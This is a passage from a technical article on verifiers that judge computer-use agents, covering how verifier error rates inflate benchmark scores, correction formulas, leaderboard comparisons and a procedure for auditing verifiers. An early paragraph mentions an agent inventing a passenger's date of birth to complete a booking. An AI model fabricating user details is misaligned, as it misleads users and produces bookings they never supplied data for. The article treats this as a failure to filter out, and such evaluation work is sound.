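An agent that books the right flight after clicking back and forth for 40 steps would pass the first check but probably fail the second. Training a later agent on that attempt would teach it to be slow.

The third verifier checks whether the user has permitted an irreversible action, specified the task fully, and supplied the necessary personal details. The eight combinations of these conditions determine when the agent should stop and ask. If a user writes only "Please book me a flight", the agent has to request the missing details and then get permission before it submits the booking. If the agent invents a passenger's date of birth, the attempt is useless as training data, even if the website accepts the booking.

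The correctness filter uses the process score instead of the outcome verdict, so it can keep attempts that didn't achieve the user's goal. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the GPT-5.4 agent that produced the training attempts passed on process in 79.6% of attempts but on outcome in only 57.4%. At least 28% of the attempts that passed on process therefore failed on outcome. Some of these may be good examples, such as an agent that reports an unavailable product instead of buying a different one. But if the agent could have avoided the failure, its mistake stays in the training data.

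The 9-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5 completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for the earlier Fara-7B. Filtering doesn't explain all of that gain, because Awadallah and colleagues also changed the base model, added synthetic websites and used a stronger agent to produce the attempts. The stronger agent alone raised the attempts' success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 67% to 83% before any filtering.

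## How verifier errors change scores, and how to audit a verifier

A benchmark score is an average of verdicts, so wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel. The remaining error depends on the verifier's two error rates and on how often the agent really succeeds.

### From the true success rate to the reported one

If a share p of an agent's attempts truly succeed, the verifier passes TPR × p of all attempts correctly and FPR × (1 − p) by mistake:

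reported score = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

On the 106 web attempts labelled for Rosset and colleagues, WebJudge with o4-mini had a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.40. At those rates, two agents would score as follows:

| True success rate | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 34% | 48% |
| 50% | 44% | 20% | 64% |

The weaker agent's score is three times its true success rate. The gap between the agents shrinks from 34 points to 16, because the formula multiplies every difference in p by Youden's J, here 0.48. The judge overstates true success rates below FPR ÷ (FPR + FNR), here 77%, and understates those above it. At exactly that rate, the two kinds of error cancel. A checker that never passes a failure but rejects some successes always reports too low a score.

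Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

corrected score = (reported score − FPR) ÷ J

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Noise-corrected GRPO applies the same algebra to single rewards. Here the correction turns the 48% back into 16%.

The corrected score is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. The FPR of 0.40 comes from about 88 failed attempts, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.30 to 0.50. The same 48% would correct to about 30% with an FPR of 0.30, and to less than zero with an FPR of 0.50. An agent that this judge scores at 48% could therefore have a true success rate anywhere from near zero to about 30%. Dividing by J also roughly doubles the sampling error in the score.

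### When the error rates come from another agent

Correcting one agent's score with verifier error rates measured on another agent can give the wrong result. Rosset and colleagues' rescoring of three web benchmarks shows why. They compared each benchmark's own verifier with the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts, for Fara-7B and for an agent built on GPT-5. The last column below corrects the GPT-5 agent's original score using error rates measured on Fara-7B.

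| Benchmark | Fara-7B, original | Fara-7B, rescored | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, rescored | GPT-5, corrected with Fara-7B's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 71.0% | 78% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 48.6% | 65% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 39.9% | 61% |

On Online-Mind2Web, correcting GPT-5's score with error rates borrowed from Fara-7B raises it by 3 points, while rescoring lowers it by 13. The correction removes far too few wrong passes because the original verifier's false positive rate was about twice as high for GPT-5 as for Fara-7B.

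Rescoring also changed the gaps between the agents' scores. GPT-5's lead grew from 16 points to 33 on WebVoyager and fell from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench. GPT-5 stayed ahead on all three benchmarks, but rescoring could have reversed the order of two agents with similar scores.

The rescored figures contain errors too. Correcting GPT-5's 71.0% on WebVoyager with the Universal Verifier's error rates from Fara-7B's 140 human-labelled attempts gives an impossible 104%, so the verifier's error rates must be different for GPT-5. Those rates are unknown because Rosset and colleagues had people label only Fara-7B's attempts. The Universal Verifier is strict, so GPT-5's true success rate on WebVoyager may lie between 71.0% and 90.6%.

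### Are the leading agents really apart?

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as of 7 August, given here as success rates rather than partial scores. Among models that work only through the graphical interface, Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4% and Muse Spark 1.1 with 80.7%. An agent framework that can also run code reached 90.2%.

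The known checker errors can't simply be applied to these results. Cui and colleagues found that OSWorld-Verified's checkers accepted 202 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 236 true successes, a TPR of 86%. If the checkers had the same TPR for every agent and never passed a failure, no agent could score above 86%, and Fable 5's corrected score would be slightly over 100%. The newer agents may solve tasks in ways the checkers expect, or the maintainers may have repaired more checkers since then. Some of the passes could also be wrong.

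Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine of 361 tasks. Fable 5 failed about 51 tasks and Opus 5 about 60. If a fifth of those FAIL verdicts were wrong, as they were for Sonnet 4.5, about 10 of Fable 5's failures and 12 of Opus 5's would become successes, and the lead would hardly change. The order would reverse only if Opus 5 had at least ten more wrong FAIL verdicts than Fable 5. That seems unlikely, though the AndroidWorld corrections showed that checker errors can affect agents very unevenly.

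Variation between runs is at least as serious a problem. Most of the results come from a single run, and the leaderboard lists their standard deviation as 0.0, although one run can't show variation. Holo3, one of the few agents with two runs, has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. R&D World (2026), using the developers' own documents, lists 85.0% for Fable 5, a point below the official result. Reading the roughly 111 failures of the top two models, fewer attempts than Dong and colleagues reviewed, would settle the checker question, but measuring variation would take repeated runs.

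Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are harder to compare. Steel, which maintains a public leaderboard, listed these among others in late November 2026:

| Agent | Partial score | Binary completion | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
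| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |

Three of these agents, Simular Sai, Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3, rank in the opposite order on binary completion. Steel sorts its leaderboard by partial score, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, so the two sites can show the same agents in different orders.

Scores also depend on test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol has a partial score of 62.6% in OpenAI's launch figures and 65.7% on the offline subset. Fable 5.1's binary completion is 41.7% here, but a result from early September put it above 45%. With 108 tasks, each task is worth 0.9 points of binary completion. The 0.6-point gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 is therefore smaller than one task, while the two tasks whose checkers Shi and colleagues criticised are together worth 1.9 points.

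### An audit in six steps

Anyone who relies on a verifier needs its error rates for the agents it will judge. The methods that worked in earlier audits, and the gaps they left, suggest this procedure:

1. Write down what counts as success, with rulings on borderline cases. Rosset and colleagues' guidelines forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6 but not one that buys a warranty nobody requested. They leave open whether an agent may name the main venue of a conference and omit the secondary one. Labellers should practise on attempts that don't count towards the result. Dong and colleagues set aside 8 of their 158 attempts for this.
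2. Sample both PASS and FAIL verdicts at random, from several agents of different strength. Spread the sample over many tasks and applications.
3. Have two people label each attempt without seeing the verifier's verdict, each other's labels or the agent's name. Give them the final files or database records as well as the screenshots, and let them answer "unclear".
4. Have a third person settle disputes from the evidence. Keep the original labels, and report how often the two people disagreed and how many cases stayed unclear.
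5. Publish a confusion table for each agent, with intervals for both error rates.
6. Repeat the audit when the agent, the verifier or the tasks change, and record exact versions. Dong and colleagues' records name the Claude Sonnet family but not the version, so nobody can exactly repeat its share of the labelling.

The definition in step 1 can affect whether a score looks inflated. GPT-5's original score of 62.0% on Online-Mind2Web is well above the Universal Verifier's outcome rate of 48.6% but slightly below its process rate of 64.9%.

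Step 6 matters because a verifier can become less accurate as the agent it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from outside computer use, a verifier that worked without reference answers. As the model it judged got stronger, the share of wrong answers it accepted (its FPR) rose from 32% to 83%. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An audit should therefore break down errors by task difficulty as well as by agent.

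### From sampled verdicts to error rates

Suppose a verifier passes 400 of an agent's 1,000 attempts and fails 600, and people label a random 100 from each group. They find 12 wrong passes and 9 wrong fails. The groups differ in size, so the auditor has to scale each one up before calculating the rates:

| | Verifier returns PASS | Verifier returns FAIL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 352 | 54 | 406 |
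| Truly failed | 48 | 546 | 594 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The FPR is 48 of 594, or 8.1%, and the FNR is 54 of 406, or 13.3%. Without scaling, the 200 labels would have given an FPR of 11.7% and an FNR of 9.3%, wrongly suggesting that false positives are the more common error. The reported score of 40% is close to the true rate of 40.6%, yet about one verdict in ten is wrong. Those errors could be acceptable in a benchmark, but in a training run they would produce 102 wrong rewards.

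The same scaling converts a wrong-fail share into an FNR, provided the auditor knows how many attempts the verifier passed:

FNR = wrong fails ÷ (wrong fails + correct passes)

In Dong and colleagues' sample, 10.7% of the attempts that the checker marked as failed were actually successful. If a checker had that same wrong-fail share and never passed a failed attempt, its FNR (the share of successful attempts it rejects) would be 30% for an agent it passes 20% of the time and 2.6% for one it passes 80% of the time, so the wrong-fail share alone doesn't show whether a checker is strict.

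### What a clean sample allows

Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena failures. If a share x of all such verdicts were wrong, 24 random ones would all be correct with probability (1 − x)²⁴. That probability is 5% when x is 11.7%, so finding no errors in 24 cases is still consistent with an error rate of about 12%. Lowering this upper limit to 5% takes 59 cases with no errors, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. An FPR is measured only on attempts that truly failed, so if an agent succeeds 80% of the time, collecting 299 failures takes about 1,500 attempts.

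These limits assume independent cases, but a faulty checker tends to repeat its mistake on every attempt at the same task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answer checkers in which errors on eight attempts at the same problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that level, eight attempts at each of 100 tasks carry about as much information as 170 independent attempts:

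effective sample = 800 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 170

Shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation, but with a fixed labelling budget, an auditor usually learns more from labelling one attempt at each of many tasks than several attempts at each of a few.

### Reference labels can be wrong

An audit can count a labeling error as a verifier error. Wan and colleagues point out that OmniGUIRewardBench, a public test set for judges, takes its labels from rule-based checkers. The rules therefore score an F1 of 100% against those labels by construction, compared with 67.1% on AgentRewardBench, where experts supplied the labels. If a judge is more accurate than the rules, it loses points on OmniGUIRewardBench whenever it correctly disagrees with them.

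Expert labels can be disputed too. Rosset and colleagues' expert rejected 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench successes (95% interval for the share rejected: 14% to 44%). In one, the agent had to find an item illustrated with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. Measured against the original labels, a judge that matched all the expert's verdicts would appear to miss about 27% of these successes. But the expert worked from Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so some of the disputes may concern the definition of success. The expert also reviewed no attempts labelled as failures, so the review could only lower the success rate.

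Using a model to find bad labels carries a different risk, that the labels will be biased towards that model's verdicts. For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues had one annotator check every label twice, then had Codex flag suspicious ones. Two people reviewed the 51 it flagged, corrected 12 and discarded 7 cases they couldn't settle. The corrections were probably improvements, since a person who took no part in the labelling matched the final labels only 80.9% of the time. But Codex was also one of the judges tested on the benchmark, where it had the highest F1. The corrections presumably all moved labels towards its verdicts, while any error it shared with the annotator went unflagged. Wan and colleagues could have avoided this bias by flagging labels with a model they didn't test.

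### Annotators who saw the verifier's reasoning

Rosset and colleagues measured how much a verifier can influence the people checking it. At least two annotators judged each of the 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts. They first saw the task, the attempt and the criteria from the Universal Verifier's rubric, but no scores. They then saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, or 16.6%. In 31 of these cases, they switched from success to failure after the verifier had reported a failure. Two other changes moved towards the verifier's verdict, and one moved away from it. The published rates imply that the share of attempts labelled successful fell from about 28% to about 16%. The verifier's measured false negative rate fell from 0.62 to 0.35, although its verdicts had not changed.

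Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. One user asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters, and an annotator at first accepted its choice, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the same results. In another case, an agent listed the services at a UPS location, but no screenshot showed those services. The annotator had assumed the list was probably right.

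The experiment can't show how many changes came from better evidence and how many from deference to the verifier. Showing a control group equally confident reasoning for the opposite verdict could have separated the two. If those annotators also changed their minds often, the informed labels would be less trustworthy. Even the first stage wasn't fully independent, since the annotators already knew from the verifier's rubric what to look for.

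An auditor can still use the verifier's reasoning to catch missed details. A third person could read the case for success and the case for failure without knowing which came from the verifier, then check both against the evidence. Reporting the error rates under both the blind and the revised labels would show how much the review changed the rates.

### What a review of disagreements misses

Labelling is expensive, so researchers often review only the attempts on which two verifiers disagree. In Wan and colleagues' blind re-check of about 1,000 OmniGUIRewardBench attempts, the reviewer saw only the 71 on which Codex and the rules disagreed, and agreed with Codex on 48 of them.

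Codex was about 93% accurate against the original labels. Correcting the 48 labels raises that to almost 98%, but this assumes that Codex and the rules were right whenever they agreed. Nobody reviewed those attempts, so an error they shared, such as accepting an unsaved file, would have been missed. The 98% is therefore an upper limit on Codex's accuracy, unless the reviewer wrongly sided with the rules in some cases.

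Checking a random sample of the agreements would help estimate the number of hidden errors. If a reviewer checked 60 of the roughly 930 agreements and found no errors, the true error rate among them could still be almost 5%, or about 45 hidden errors. That is nearly as many as the 48 label errors the review found. The 30 agreements in Dong and colleagues' human review are a useful check, but they are too few to rule out a substantial number of shared errors.

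### Thresholds that guarantee an error rate

Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so a developer has to choose the threshold for PASS. Wan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave SeekJudge the highest Youden's J on labelled attempts. A developer who is mainly concerned about one kind of error can limit its rate instead. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for verifiers that score an agent after every step. It limits the false alarm rate, the share of successful attempts that the system wrongly flags as failures, which corresponds to the FNR here.

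1. Collect labelled attempts with their step scores, and split them into two sets.
2. Use one set to train a simple classifier for each step. From the scores so far, it estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed.
3. Convert that estimate into a ratio that says how much more typical these scores are of failures than of successes. If half of all attempts succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.
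4. For each successful attempt in the other set, record the highest ratio it reached at any step. Choose a threshold that few of these maximums exceed.
5. Flag a new attempt as soon as its ratio passes the threshold.

Using the maximum matters because a system that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm.

The developer chooses the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α, and the acceptable risk, δ, that the threshold's true false alarm rate will exceed α. The second set must contain at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) successes. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, the minimum is 29, by the same calculation as for the clean WorkArena sample. With exactly 29 successes, the threshold is the highest ratio that any of them reached. With fewer than the minimum, the method never flags anything, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the system useless.

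Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on mathematics and question answering, not on graphical interfaces. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false alarm rate of 40%. E-valuator flagged 78% of the failed attempts and 31% of the successful ones. Applying a threshold of 0.4 directly to the verifier's scores flagged 84% of the failures and 60% of the successes. On a mathematics benchmark, stopping flagged attempts early cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

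The same procedure can limit missed failures, which matters more when verdicts serve as rewards. Suppose a developer has final scores for 200 attempts that truly failed and wants an FPR of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The developer then needs a threshold that passes at most 4 of the 200, or 2%. The margin below 5% allows for the chance that the sample contains unusually few failures the verifier would pass. A stricter threshold raises the FNR, which the developer has to measure separately on successful attempts.

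The guarantee holds only for new attempts that resemble the labelled ones, and only if the labels are right. It covers the average over all attempts, so the error rate in one application can be much higher. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's attempts, so the guarantee for a threshold set before training may no longer hold after many updates. The developer then has to label new attempts and set the threshold again.
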